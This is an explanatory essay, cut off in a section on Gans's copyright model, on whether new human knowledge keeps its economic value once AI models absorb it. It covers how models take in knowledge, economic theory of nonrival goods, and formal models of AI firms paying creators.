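# Will New Human Knowledge Keep Its Economic Value Once AI Models Absorb It?

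## The question, and how models take in what people know

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions using knowledge that people produced, including news reports, scientific papers, manuals, forum posts and worked examples. A model can pass new knowledge on to any number of users at very little cost, sometimes within hours after it first appears. Most people who produce this knowledge need an income from the work. Economists, publishers, courts and AI companies disagree about whether that income can last.

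A hypothetical independent analyst follows the market for electrical equipment. Over three months she calls forty buyers and manufacturers and works out how long a utility now has to wait for a large transformer, a figure nobody had published. One morning she puts a 10,000-word report on her website, and by noon a trade magazine has run a summary. That evening an engineer asks a chatbot how long the wait is. The chatbot's software queries a search index and gets back the magazine's summary, and the model writes a two-sentence answer with the analyst's figure and a link to the magazine. The analyst gets no visit or sale from this, and the answer may not mention her.

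The analyst's figure may be worth a great deal to society if utilities order earlier and fewer towns wait for power. It may be worth almost nothing to the company that runs the chatbot, since hardly any customer would leave over one missing answer. Neither value determines what the analyst earns. People often confuse the three in public debate, as when someone infers from an AI company's revenue that each writer is owed a large sum, or from the low price of an article that nobody needs journalism.

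### Terms

Economists call a good nonrival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. The transformer figure is nonrival, unlike a sandwich, because ten thousand engineers can plan around it as easily as one. A good is excludable if its owner can withhold it from people who do not pay. Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer built theories of invention and growth on the fact that knowledge is nonrival and only partly excludable.

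A nonrival good is a public good if it is open to everyone and a club good if access to it is restricted. *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, by Vincent and Pham, classifies the public archive of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, as a public good and commercial AI services as club goods. The analyst's report is a club good while it is behind a password. Access to her figure is harder to restrict than access to her text, because copyright protects wording but not facts.

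Appropriability is the share of the value of new knowledge that its producer collects. If the report saves utilities $10 million and earns the analyst $50,000, she has appropriated half of one percent of that value. Lead time is the period in which a producer has knowledge that rivals and models do not yet have. An investment fund that pays to see the report on the Friday before publication is buying three days of lead time.

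Marginal value is what one more work or data point adds, given everything already available. Total value is what people would lose if a whole body of works or data were missing. A fifth report on transformer delays has little marginal value, even though the total value of reporting on the power industry is large. An AI company that bargains with analysts one at a time risks only the marginal value of each analyst's work, because it would lose the total value only if it lost all the analysts together.

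### Three routes into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives very large collections of text and other data and predicts each next fragment. After each batch, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar predictions slightly better. The analyst's report survives only as a slight change in the weights, which later text can erase. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments with fictional facts, in which knowledge built up through many small updates and decayed unless the fact appeared again.

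Repetition therefore matters a good deal. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added made-up facts to the training text of models with 360 million weights and varied how often each fact appeared. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and flattened near 1,000. Commercial models are far larger and may need fewer repetitions. Still, a model is unlikely to retain a report that appears once, on one website. It is more likely to retain a figure that newspapers, blogs and later papers have repeated, with or without the analyst's name.

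Pretraining is also slow. Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and is released some months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists training data up to January 2026 and a release on 9 June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and LLM Reference, a directory of models, dates the model's announcement to 3 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows the shortest gap of the three, with data up to June and a release on 1 September. A report published just after a cutoff takes even longer to be absorbed, because that requires a model with newer data. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so none of them has reliable knowledge of a report from July.

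Training a model is extremely expensive, but almost none of the cost comes from any single document. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Experiments cost more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at around $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models that it released. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's total bill for computing and infrastructure had reached nearly $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Adding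 one more report to a run that will happen anyway costs next to nothing, and nobody would start a run earlier just to include it.

Post-training is the later training that shapes a model with examples of good answers, grades for its attempts and practice tasks. Professionals write many of these, so the company pays for their time as well as for computing. The results reach users only when the company releases the next version. Post-training is better for teaching skills than for adding news. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts, one at a time, into the weights of small open models from the Qwen3 family. A typical fact concerned a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the researchers trained each fact as a repeated statement, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier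 facts correctly. With 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model, given the relevant fact in the prompt, reached 91%, though under more lenient marking.

Outsiders have little access to this route in any case. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers train models on their own examples, but the company's price list, *Flagship models*, lists it as closed to new users.

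Retrieval does not change a model's weights. When a user asks a question, software looks up documents and places them in the context window, the text the model uses to compose its reply. Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that the model answers directly on settled matters, such as basic science, but issues a search query for news, prices and other things likely to have changed. Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, and the model may then issue more queries. A single fact typically takes one to three, and a comparison can take ten or more. The final answer links to its sources.

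Anthropic and OpenAI both charge one cent per search ($10 for 1,000), plus their usual rate for the text that comes back. Anthropic equates a million tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text for a model, with about 555,000 words, so the analyst's 10,000-word report is about 18,000 tokens. Processing the whole report would cost about 14 cents with Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million tokens, and less than a fifth of a cent at the lowest rate for Anthropic's cheapest current model. The magazine's summary would cost a small fraction of either amount.

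"Instantly" is roughly true of this route. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each question was about a detail in a BBC story from the same day. Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. With web search off, scores ranged from 51% to 61%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The BBC is a favourable case because search engines index it well. Accuracy also fell by about 16 points on one day's questions when the researchers removed the answer options. Most errors occurred because the chatbots failed to find the right page, often for very local details. Search engines must also index a page before chatbots can find it this way. In *Confirmed*, Solis reports a small test in which ChatGPT could not find a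 page shortly after it went online.

Suzgun and colleagues also counted citations, and found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 90% without once citing the BBC. The BBC instructs many AI crawlers to stay away and has threatened legal action against firms that scrape its site without permission, but other websites carried the same facts. The analyst has the same problem on a smaller scale. She can close her own site, but her figure will still reach models through everyone who repeated it.

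She has some choice among the routes. OpenAI uses one crawler to collect text that it may train on, another for ChatGPT's search and a third to fetch pages when a user's request calls for them, according to the marketing firm Express Writers, which draws on its own server logs. A site owner can ask OpenAI to keep the first crawler off the site and still allow the other two.

### Kinds of knowledge

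All three routes need a record, so knowledge that nobody has written down, filmed or otherwise captured does not enter a model. Even when knowledge is recorded, a public copy conveys some kinds far more completely than others.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What a public copy gives a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported facts | The current wait for a transformer | Nearly everything; one sentence is enough |
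| Research results | A trial in which a drug shortened hospital stays | The conclusion, though confidence in it rests on data and on other people's checks |
| Methods | A procedure for forecasting equipment shortages | The steps, though users may still lack the skill or the instruments |
| Style | A columnist's voice | Little from one piece, a passable imitation from many |
| Practical judgement | A sense of which manufacturers' delivery dates slip | Only the part that somebody has put into words or demonstrated |
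| Private records | Order books, patient files, internal email | Nothing, as long as the owner keeps them closed |

The analyst's report mixes several of these. The headline figure is a reported fact and spreads at once. She used her sense of which sales managers are not fully truthful to decide whom to call and whom to believe, but the report doesn't include it. It could reach a model if she wrote it up, or if an AI company paid her to grade answers about the industry. It could also be revealed as a by-product of her work. Vincent and Pham give the example of programmers who use AI coding agents. The record of how someone fixed a bug, which might once have gone onto a public forum, now often ends up on the AI company's servers, where it can be used for later training unless the user has opted out.

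A model can use private records without making them available to everyone. For example, a manufacturer can load its order books into a retrieval system that only its own staff may query. The model answers from those records, and only the manufacturer benefits from them. OpenAI charges ten cents per gigabyte per day to store such files, with the first gigabyte free.

### Where a producer's income comes from

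Easy copying affects some sources of income more than others. A wage or commission is paid before the work is released. If a utility pays the analyst $40,000 to find out the waiting time for its own planning, the analyst keeps the money even if a chatbot later repeats the finding, and the utility may keep the report private. A newspaper reporter's wage is less secure than it looks, because the newspaper funds it from what readers and advertisers pay later. If copying reduces that revenue, the next budget has less money for wages.

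AI companies have paid some publishers for licences, which give permission to use their work. But the analyst can count on selling one only if she has something to withhold, because a company has little reason to pay for what it can lawfully take. Her bargaining power also depends on whether the buyer needs her report specifically or would accept any decent report on the subject. Copies of her report on other people's sites weaken her position in both respects.

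Subscribers pay for new issues, so free copies of last year's issues do limited harm. The publisher needs to protect the lead time on new issues. If a chatbot relays the main finding of each issue on the day it comes out, readers who wanted only the headline number may cancel. Readers who use the full tables or call the analyst with questions have more reason to stay.

Other producers give the knowledge away and sell something that goes with it. Advertising is the most exposed, because it needs people to visit the page, and they have no reason to visit once a chatbot has given them a complete answer. Vincent and Pham trace this worry back to 2015, when Google had begun to display material from Wikipedia in its own results without attribution. Visits bring Wikipedia new volunteers and donations, so reusing its articles could deprive it of both, a problem they call the paradox of reuse. Whether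 websites have lost clicks to AI is an empirical question. Producers who sell services or depend on their reputation can benefit from reuse. A consultant, for example, gets free publicity when a chatbot repeats her findings to thousands of engineers, provided that it names her.

Grants and prizes pay for knowledge without any sale. A chemist on a public grant loses no income when a model repeats her result, and wide copying may be what the funder wanted. But it could eventually hurt her funding, because funders look for signs that people use the work, and a result that reaches its users through a chatbot may leave fewer citations and downloads.

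## What the economics of nonrival goods predicts

### The price of information that already exists

The analyst's problem is much older than chatbots. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated invention broadly, as the production of knowledge, and concluded that competitive markets would not pay for enough of it. Much of the later theory either builds on his reasons or disputes them.

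Once the transformer figure exists, passing it to one more engineer costs almost nothing, so the efficient price is also almost nothing. At $500 a copy, an engineer who would have gained $300 from it goes without, and nobody is better off as a result. But three months earlier, before the analyst made her calls, she would have had no reason to start if she expected a price of zero. A positive price gives her a reason, though the more she earns per copy, the further use of the finding falls below the efficient level.

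Charging for information is hard in any case. Without legal protection, a single buyer can end the seller's monopoly by copying what he bought. The owner could keep the information and profit from using it herself, but she may be poorly equipped to do so (the analyst does not own a power grid). Legal protection helps only in part, because productive use tends to reveal the information. Arrow's example is the discovery that a metal resists high heat. Under a complete system of property rights, everyone who chose the metal for that reason would have to pay. So would any inventor whom the result prompted to test related metals, and the users of whatever that inventor found. Actual patent laws cover far less. The problem is worst for basic research, because its main use is in further research, where its contribution is hardest to trace and price.

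A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. Arrow expected buyers to base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past. A utility company that has bought ten industry reports and found most of them unhelpful will offer little for the eleventh, even if it is excellent. The seller's track record can help buyers judge the report's value, unless the seller is new.

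Arrow added risk to the list, because nobody knows in advance what research will find, and full insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. He thought that governments or other bodies not run for profit would have to finance research, as they already did to some extent. Under the contracts he discussed, the sponsor pays for the work, not the result, and past performance affects future contracts. He compared this to hiring a professional for her best judgement, and saw no reason sponsors shouldn't contract with individuals as well as firms. The utility that pays the analyst $40,000 for a private study is using roughly this kind of contract.

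### Fixed costs and market power

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) built a theory of economic growth around the problem. In its hypothetical example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. It then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design.

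Output is F(A, X), where A is the design and X is the factory and workers. Doubling X alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). It follows that if the firm pays for its factory and workers according to what each adds to output, those payments use up all the revenue. So if competition pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the firm can cover its wages and the interest on its factory, but it has nothing left to pay for the 10,000 hours of design. Anyone who pays for designs therefore needs some market power, so that they can charge more than the cost of making one more unit.

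This kind of market power need not produce large profits. In Romer's model, new firms enter until the markup on each product just covers the cost of designing it. A larger market spreads that cost over more sales and so supports more research. Chatbots greatly enlarge the audience for a finding, but this supports more research only if the producer can charge some of that audience.

According to Romer, technology alone determines whether a good is rival, but both technology and law determine whether it is excludable. The transformer figure is still nonrival, but AI has made it harder to withhold.

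Skills, unlike designs, are rival. Romer contrasted a design with a person's ability to add. The person can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. People can therefore sell their skills for wages in ordinary competitive markets without help from copyright. A model that learns a skill removes some of the protection that rivalry provides, because the company that trained it can run many copies without training each one. The analyst's sense of which sales managers to believe is still rival only as long as no model has acquired it.

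### Why finding out must pay something

Arrow and Romer wrote about knowledge that its producer sells or builds into a product. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), studied people who pay for information in order to trade on it. They disputed the theory that financial prices fully reflect all available information, arguing that if prices did, nobody could earn back the money they spent gathering it.

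In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one that returns u = θ + ε. Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Informed traders bid the price up when θ is high and down when it is low, so the others can learn something about θ for free by watching the price. They cannot learn θ exactly, because the supply of the risky asset also varies at random, and they cannot tell whether the price rose because of good news or short supply. Grossman and Stiglitz call this random variation in supply noise.

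Traders switch between paying and watching until both do equally well. If both kinds of trader exist, the condition for this is

e^(ac) × √[Var(u | θ) / Var(u | P)] = 1

where a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. Var(u | θ) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has paid, and Var(u | P) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has only seen the price. Rearranged, the condition is Var(u | P) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac). If a times c is 0.05, for instance, people who rely on the price must face about 10.5% more variance than people who paid. A price that revealed everything would make the two variances equal, and the condition could then hold only if information cost nothing.

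Unless information is very expensive, a market without noise has no stable outcome. If some traders pay for information, the price reveals what they learned, so each of them would do better to stop paying. If nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, so someone can profit by paying. Noise makes a stable outcome possible. When noise increases, more traders buy information, just enough to keep the price as informative as before.

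Part of this carries over if a chatbot's answer replaces the price. Suppose chatbots relayed every new finding immediately and in full, and the only reward for a finding was knowing it first. Nobody would pay for investigations, and the answers would go stale until fresh knowledge became valuable enough to pay for again. If this argument holds, people will pay for fewer investigations, mostly where answers are late, wrong or incomplete. Those gaps correspond to noise in the price, and they are already small for well-indexed news, as Suzgun and colleagues found with same-day BBC stories.

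The comparison fails in two other ways. Informed traders profit by acting on what they know, whereas the analyst usually has to find a buyer for her information. The traders more closely resemble clients who use a finding themselves, such as an investment fund or a utility. Secrecy also works better outside financial markets. When many informed traders trade, they move the price and so reveal some of what they know, but a utility can order transformers early without telling a chatbot why.

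Each trader in the model is also too small to affect how much the price reveals, so none has a reason to pay for information for the others' sake. A large AI company might notice if its answers about an industry became outdated, and it could pay for reporting itself. Predicting whether it would requires economic models of generative AI, but an older result of Arrow's is relevant. He compared a monopolist who invents a cheaper process with an independent inventor who licenses the process to a competitive industry. If a major invention raises the monopolist's profit from $10 million to $12 million, it is worth only the extra $2 million to him, while the inventor could collect the whole $12 million in royalties. By the same reasoning, an AI company with no serious rivals gains less from better answers than one competing for customers.

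### Selling the first copy

Michele Boldrin and David Levine dispute the argument that cheap copying makes market power necessary. In *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2002), they gave creators only a "right of first sale." A creator may sell her first copy for whatever buyers will offer, but the buyers may then copy it and resell it in competition with her.

The first copy can fetch a high price because all later copies have to come from it. A printer who expects a new novel to bring in $40,000 before competition drives down the price will pay up to $40,000 for the manuscript. If the novelist gave up $30,000 of other earnings to write it, any price above $30,000 leaves her better off. People will generally create a work if it costs them no more than the first copy will sell for. Boldrin and Levine point to the nineteenth-century American publishers who paid English authors for early copies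 of books that US copyright did not cover.

Boldrin and Levine (2005), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, a later version of the paper, give the price of the first copy in a simple case. One copy exists at the start. Each copy turns into β copies by the next period, even while people are using it, so there are βᵗ copies after t periods. The factor δ, which is less than one, discounts later income, and u′ is what people will pay to use one more copy for one period. The first copy is then worth

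q₀ = u′(1) + βδu′(β) + β²δ²u′(β²) + …

The term u′(1) is the value of lead time, meaning the income from the first period, when only one copy exists. Each later term is the discounted value of the number of copies times the price of using one.

Faster copying means a larger β, which doesn't change the first term. The effect on the later terms depends on the elasticity of demand, or how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of 2, halving the price quadruples sales, so revenue doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price raises sales by only 41%, so revenue falls by 29%. Cheap copying therefore makes the first copy more valuable when demand is elastic. Boldrin and Levine argue that the price of a copy can approach zero even if total revenue does not.

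Reason's *Creation Myths* (2003) collected other economists' replies to Boldrin and Levine. Benjamin Klein argued that if demand for music were really elastic, record companies would price CDs as low as possible, and they did not. Boldrin and Levine answer that real sellers have production costs and limited capacity, so their prices do not settle whether demand is elastic. Romer objected that a right of first sale would give new drugs "instant generic status". A rival could buy one pill, analyse it and start production, so nobody would pay millions for the first few pills. Robert Lucas thought the theory's mathematics was correct and asked where it applied. He expected people to go on writing songs without copyright, but doubted that companies would spend millions on drugs that others could quickly copy.

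By that test, the transformer figure looks more like a drug than a song. A limited number of utilities and manufacturers need it, and a lower price will not create many more. Even if demand were elastic, the analyst would benefit only if the extra revenue reached her. In the 2005 version, Boldrin and Levine allow some copies to go unpaid, and the creator earns nothing from those copies or from any made from them. If half of each new generation goes unpaid, only an eighth of the copies still earn the creator anything after three rounds. A chatbot that finds the analyst's figure in a magazine's free summary is using an unpaid copy.

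Robert Solow, another economist Reason consulted, suggested testing what happens when the interval between invention and copying shrinks. Quah (2002) did so in *24/7 competitive innovation* by letting people act faster and faster as technology advances, and recovered the traditional result that competitive markets fail. Boldrin and Levine partly agree, conceding that the opening term effectively falls to zero if the periods themselves get shorter. Exclusive knowledge worth $2,000 a day is worth about $83 if the exclusivity lasts an hour. The first copy could still be valuable if demand is elastic, but if demand is inelastic, the creator loses both sources of income at once.

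Quah found that competitive markets could be efficient even with cheap copying when he let consumers as well as owners make and sell copies, and treated nonrivalry as distinct from unlimited reproduction. The damage came from the speed of copying. Chatbots copy short facts fastest, while a forecasting method that takes readers months to master keeps its lead time for longer.

Boldrin and Levine's more robust suggestion is to give the copies away and sell something that becomes more valuable as they spread. A song raises demand for the singer's concerts, and a program raises demand for advice from the people who wrote it, so faster copying always helps the creator. In 2002 the software company Red Hat sold its version of the free operating system Linux for $59.95 and far outsold competitors who legally offered the same software for $16. Red Hat later gave a version away and charged between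 $349 and $2,499 a year for one that came with support from its own engineers. This approach may stop working if a chatbot can handle support questions as well as the engineers, because it would then compete with the advice as well as the software.

### Data that many firms can use

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) applies the theory to location histories, medical records and driving data. Many firms can use the same records at once, so society may gain if they all do, even after accounting for the loss of privacy. But a firm that owns the records may refuse to sell them because it fears a rival will use them to build a better product and take its customers.

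Their column *Consumers should own their data* uses Tesla as an example. If other carmakers could also learn from the records of Tesla's drivers, cars would become safer and self-driving cars would arrive sooner. Suppose sharing the records would add $1 million to the profits of each of four rivals and cost Tesla $5 million in lost business. The rivals would together pay at most $4 million, so Tesla would refuse to share, even if safer cars were worth $20 million to the public.

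Drivers have no market share to protect, so if they owned the records, they would weigh only the fees against their privacy and could sell to all five companies. In the model, driver ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. Tesla would have to charge more for its cars because it would no longer get exclusive data from them, but the fees could make up for the higher price.

The effect of ownership is less clear for someone like the analyst. In slides for a talk in March 2020, Jones and Tonetti gave machine learning as their standard example, with data as an input that improves a product. They deliberately left out data that help a person or firm make a better-informed decision. Their framework therefore covers a columnist's archive that helps a model write well, but not the current wait for a transformer, which is valuable because it helps utilities decide when to order. The Center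 for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects more generally that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry.

Drivers also produce their records by driving, so even a small fee is a bonus. The analyst, however, has to recover the cost of three months' work, and a right to sell to many buyers does not guarantee a price that covers it. Arrow's single-buyer problem also applies, because once one AI company has paid for her figure and put it in public answers, the others can copy it.

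### A report with thirty days of lead time

Suppose an analyst spends $60,000, including her own pay, to produce a report. It earns $2,000 a day while only she and her customers have its findings, and nothing after that. To break even, she needs a lead time of $60,000 / $2,000 = 30 days. If only half of her investigations turn up anything she can sell, each success also has to cover the cost of a failure, so she needs 60 days.

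Now suppose chatbots relay the findings after one day. She earns $2,000 and loses $58,000. Engineers who would have waited a month for the figure get it the next morning, so the report is worth more to society if she still writes it. But she won't write it if she expects the loss. If the report would have saved utilities $10 million, they lose all of that because she would have been $58,000 short. The AI company may hardly notice one missing answer.

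| Way to close the gap | An amount that would do it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Charge more for the one day | $60,000 instead of $2,000 | A client gains at least that much from a day's head start |
| Take commissions in advance | 12 utilities pay $5,000 each | They pay although each would prefer to leave it to the others |
| Sell related services | 116 hours of consulting at $500 | Clients know whose finding it was and still need her help |
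| Keep part of the report closed | $200 a day for a further 290 days | The full tables are worth paying for once the headline is free |
| License it to AI companies | Five companies pay $11,600 each | They cannot get the findings elsewhere for nothing |
| Find a grant | $58,000 | A funder cares about the result and needs no return |
| Do the research more cheaply | A cost of $2,000 | Competitors cannot do it as cheaply |

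A one-day lead is worth most to people who can trade on it. Boldrin and Levine cite an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that an innovator can buy or sell assets before announcing a discovery, and that her profit can far exceed the discovery's value to society. A fund might well pay $60,000 for early word of a shortage that will move share prices, but it would pay nothing for a finding that helps small towns maintain old transformers, however useful. If lead time shrinks everywhere, the work still funded by selling early access will tend to be news that moves markets.

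Commissions avoid the copying problem but invite free riding. If the report would save each of the twelve utilities $20,000, all of them gain by paying $5,000 each, but each would gain more by letting the other eleven pay. Boldrin and Levine suggest that creators could take conditional orders in advance. The analyst might start work only if all twelve sign, so that none can drop out and still get the report. Utilities outside the group would benefit for free, which does no harm once the cost is covered. The twelve would still have to judge the report before it exists, based only on the analyst's record.

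Cheaper research is in one way the most hopeful entry, because technology that speeds up copying can also cut the cost of creation. Boldrin and Levine cite an estimate that the cost of a sound studio fell from $50,000 to $1,000 between 1992 and 2002. If AI tools cut the report's cost to $20,000, the analyst would need ten days of lead time instead of thirty. If she had only one day, the cost would have to fall to $2,000. At that price a competitor could afford to make the same forty calls, so the analyst might not get even one day of lead time.

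Grants, commissions and consulting all let her publish the findings on the first day at Arrow's efficient price of zero. The other sources of income depend on restricting access, whether by delaying it for a day, withholding the full tables or prohibiting unlicensed copies.

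## Formal models of AI firms and human creators

An AI company whose answers depend on fresh reporting has a reason to pay for some of it. How much it would pay, and to whom, depends on whether other companies are bidding, whether the creator can refuse, and whether someone else's work would do as well. Since 2024, economists have written several formal models of these conditions. The models differ most in how creators earn a living. In one, an AI firm pays them. In another, they sell to readers, and in a third they rely on reputation and consulting, while two other models don't include income.

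### One buyer and many creators

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, set many creators against a single AI firm. Each creator tries to find the best answer to some question, and her work contains that answer plus an error. Part of the error is her own, and she can shrink it by working harder. The rest comes from something that creators have in common, such as a fashion, a prejudice or a wrong figure that everyone has copied. Creator i supplies

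sᵢ = X + εᵢ + βᵢη

where X is the best answer, εᵢ is her own error, η is the common error and βᵢ is her exposure to it. The analyst who phones forty companies has a β near zero, while a blogger who rewrites a press release has a high one. The firm combines everyone's work into an estimate of X and earns more as the estimate becomes more precise.

If the firm is allowed to take the work without paying, it does, and creators make no effort. This result follows directly from the assumption that creators have no readers, salary or clients. The model describes an analyst whose only income is licence fees.

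The less obvious result is that strong copyright also leaves creators with too little reason to work. Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort adds $100 to the firm's revenue. Each further unit costs her more than the last, reaching $50 after five units and $100 after ten. Society gains from every unit up to the tenth. But the firm sets one price for all her units, so to get ten it would have to pay $100 for each and make no profit. It makes the most profit, $250, by offering $50, and she then supplies five units. That is half the best level of effort, and society loses $125 compared with ten units. Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony.

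Imitators lose less of their effort. If a hundred bloggers rewrite the same press release, the first version is useful and the rest add little. The best outcome already asks for little work from each of them, so the firm saves little by asking for less. In a very large market of identical imitators, effort falls to about 79% of the best level, compared with 50% for a fully original creator. (The 79% is one divided by the cube root of two. The value of further effort falls with the square of the effort already made, which makes the firm's cutback much smaller.)

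Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty, meaning that the gap between what a creator does and what it would be best for her to do is larger for an original creator than for an imitator. Despite the name, original creators still earn more per unit than imitators in the market the paper describes. In some cases the firm even buys more from an imitator than would be ideal, to make up for the original work it has discouraged.

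A second AI firm that offered $60 a unit would weaken the result. Any difficulty in measuring effort would also weaken it, because the firm pays by the unit. Dai and colleagues suggest proxies for effort such as automated tests for code and verified credentials, which suit programming tasks better than phone calls to sales managers. They also assume that original work costs no more to produce than imitation. In practice, the analyst's forty calls cost more than the blogger's rewrite, so a price that keeps the blogger in business may be too low for the analyst.

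### The curse of precision

Low prices can eventually harm the AI model too. In a dynamic version of the theory, Dai and colleagues divide creators into innovators, who work independently, and rank-and-file creators, who rely on AI tools. As the tools improve, rank-and-file creators rely on them more, so their work has more errors in common and adds less to the next round of training.

The firm buys in bulk and cannot tell innovators from rank-and-file creators, so it offers everyone the same price. Suppose an innovator's contribution is worth $100, a rank-and-file contribution is worth almost nothing, and nine contributions in ten are rank and file. The firm will then pay no more than the average value of a contribution, about $10. Innovators who can earn more elsewhere leave. Even when their contributions become scarce, the firm does not raise its price to bring them back, because it would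 have to pay everyone the higher price.

Extra rank-and-file work cannot replace what the innovators supplied. Once all the innovators have left, the model's precision approaches a ceiling, however much work the firm buys. If every constant in the formula equals 1, the ceiling is 0.62. It would be 1 if creators' reliance on AI tools did not grow as the tools improved. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision. It resembles model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model output, except that people keep supplying new work.

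The argument depends heavily on the single price. Dai and colleagues concede that a firm able to price by type could keep paying innovators, who would then stay. They also assume that the firm considers only immediate profit, whereas a patient firm might support innovators for the sake of later models. In their equations, better tools always increase the common error, but a tool that caught the wrong figure before a blogger repeated it would reduce that error.

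### An intermediary with a two-part tariff

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators at once, somewhat like the societies that license music. It would charge a two-part tariff, a fixed sum plus a price per unit.

In the example above, the right price per unit is $100, because the creator then supplies all ten units. But the firm would then pay the full $1,000 that the work is worth, so without the fixed sum it would have no reason to take part. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, no better alternatives and no running costs to cover, the creator gives back $250 and the firm pays $750 in total. The firm keeps $250, the same as when it set the price alone, while the creator's gain after her costs doubles from $125 to $250.

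With many creators, the intermediary divides their side's gain according to what each one's work contributes. To measure each contribution, it models everyone's effort rising together from zero to the best level and adds up the value of each person's work along the way. Original creators get the largest shares because their work stays useful as the total amount of work grows.

To do any of this, the intermediary must know how original each creator is, what her effort costs and what she could earn elsewhere. Creators would have good reason to exaggerate all of these. Dai and colleagues therefore offer the scheme as a benchmark and leave open whether creators would join voluntarily. In the United States, joint bargaining would probably need an exemption from antitrust law. Prices would also become harder to set if AI training became the main use for some kind of work, because the intermediary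 could no longer look up what other buyers pay.

### Works that a model cannot do without

The β in this model measures originality by the errors that creators have in common. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) focus instead on dependence, proposing that an AI output infringes on a work if the system could not have generated the output without that work. US copyright law asks whether the output is substantially similar to protected expression, so an imitation of a novelist's style is usually lawful. Under the proposed test, the imitation could infringe if it depended on one of her novels, while a near-copy could be lawful if the system could have generated it without the original.

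In a small example of the test, style is measured only by average sentence length, and a system can blend existing styles but cannot go beyond them. Four novels average 10, 12, 20 and 30 words per sentence, so the system can produce any average from 10 to 30. Without the fourth novel it could not go above 20, so every output above 20 depends on that novel. Similarly, outputs below 12 depend on the first. Outputs between 12 and 20 depend on no single novel, because the system could still produce them after losing any one of the four.

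Now suppose thousands more novels appear. If extreme styles are very rare, the field is light-tailed, and each new record is only slightly higher than the last. The longest average might be 34 words and the next longest 33.8, so only a small part of the range depends on the record holder. Liang and Lu prove that the share of outputs that depend on any single work approaches zero as a light-tailed field grows, though it can do so slowly. Under an exponential distribution, which they count as light-tailed, the top work accounts for roughly a fifth of the range when there are 100 works, and still about 7% when there are a million.

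In a heavy-tailed field, new works keep appearing that go far beyond all earlier ones. Liang and Lu model this with the Pareto distribution, a standard description of fields with superstars. In one version, the most extreme work has a 50% chance of being at least twice as extreme as the runner-up, whether the field contains a hundred works or a million. When that happens, at least half the range depends on one work. Liang and Lu suggest that avant-garde art and literary fiction are heavy-tailed, and that genre fiction and commercial films may be light-tailed.

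A group can be essential even when none of its members is. If two novels both average 30 words, removing either one doesn't affect the system, but removing both does, so each has no marginal value even though the two have value together. Authors who sue or license together can therefore claim outputs that none of them could claim alone.

Under the test, dependence on a single work also ends once somebody publishes an output that depended on it, because that output is then another source. For example, a chatbot's answer about transformers stopped depending on the analyst as soon as the trade magazine printed her figure.

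The theory assumes that a system gains nothing new by working on its own output. An AI system that could make discoveries from existing material would depend on fewer human works over time, even in a heavy-tailed field. Liang and Lu also treat each new work as a random draw, although they expect creators would move towards the edges of a field if they were paid for being essential. Courts would struggle to apply the test exactly, because they would need a model retrained without the disputed work. They could instead check whether models that were never trained on the work produce similar outputs.

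A novelist at the edge of a heavy-tailed field would have the strongest possible claim under Liang and Lu's test. In the market that Dai and colleagues describe, she would also face the largest cut in effort. Her work is valuable because it lacks substitutes, but the only buyer takes less of it to hold down the price. Being indispensable helps her only if she can refuse to sell or find another buyer. Liang and Lu's theory does not include prices, so she might receive very little even if she won every case under their test.

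### Bargaining, liability and scarce data

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) models a creator who sells her work to readers. An AI firm can use the same work to make training cheaper. The AI product may then "leak", meaning that its users can sometimes get the content without buying it from her.

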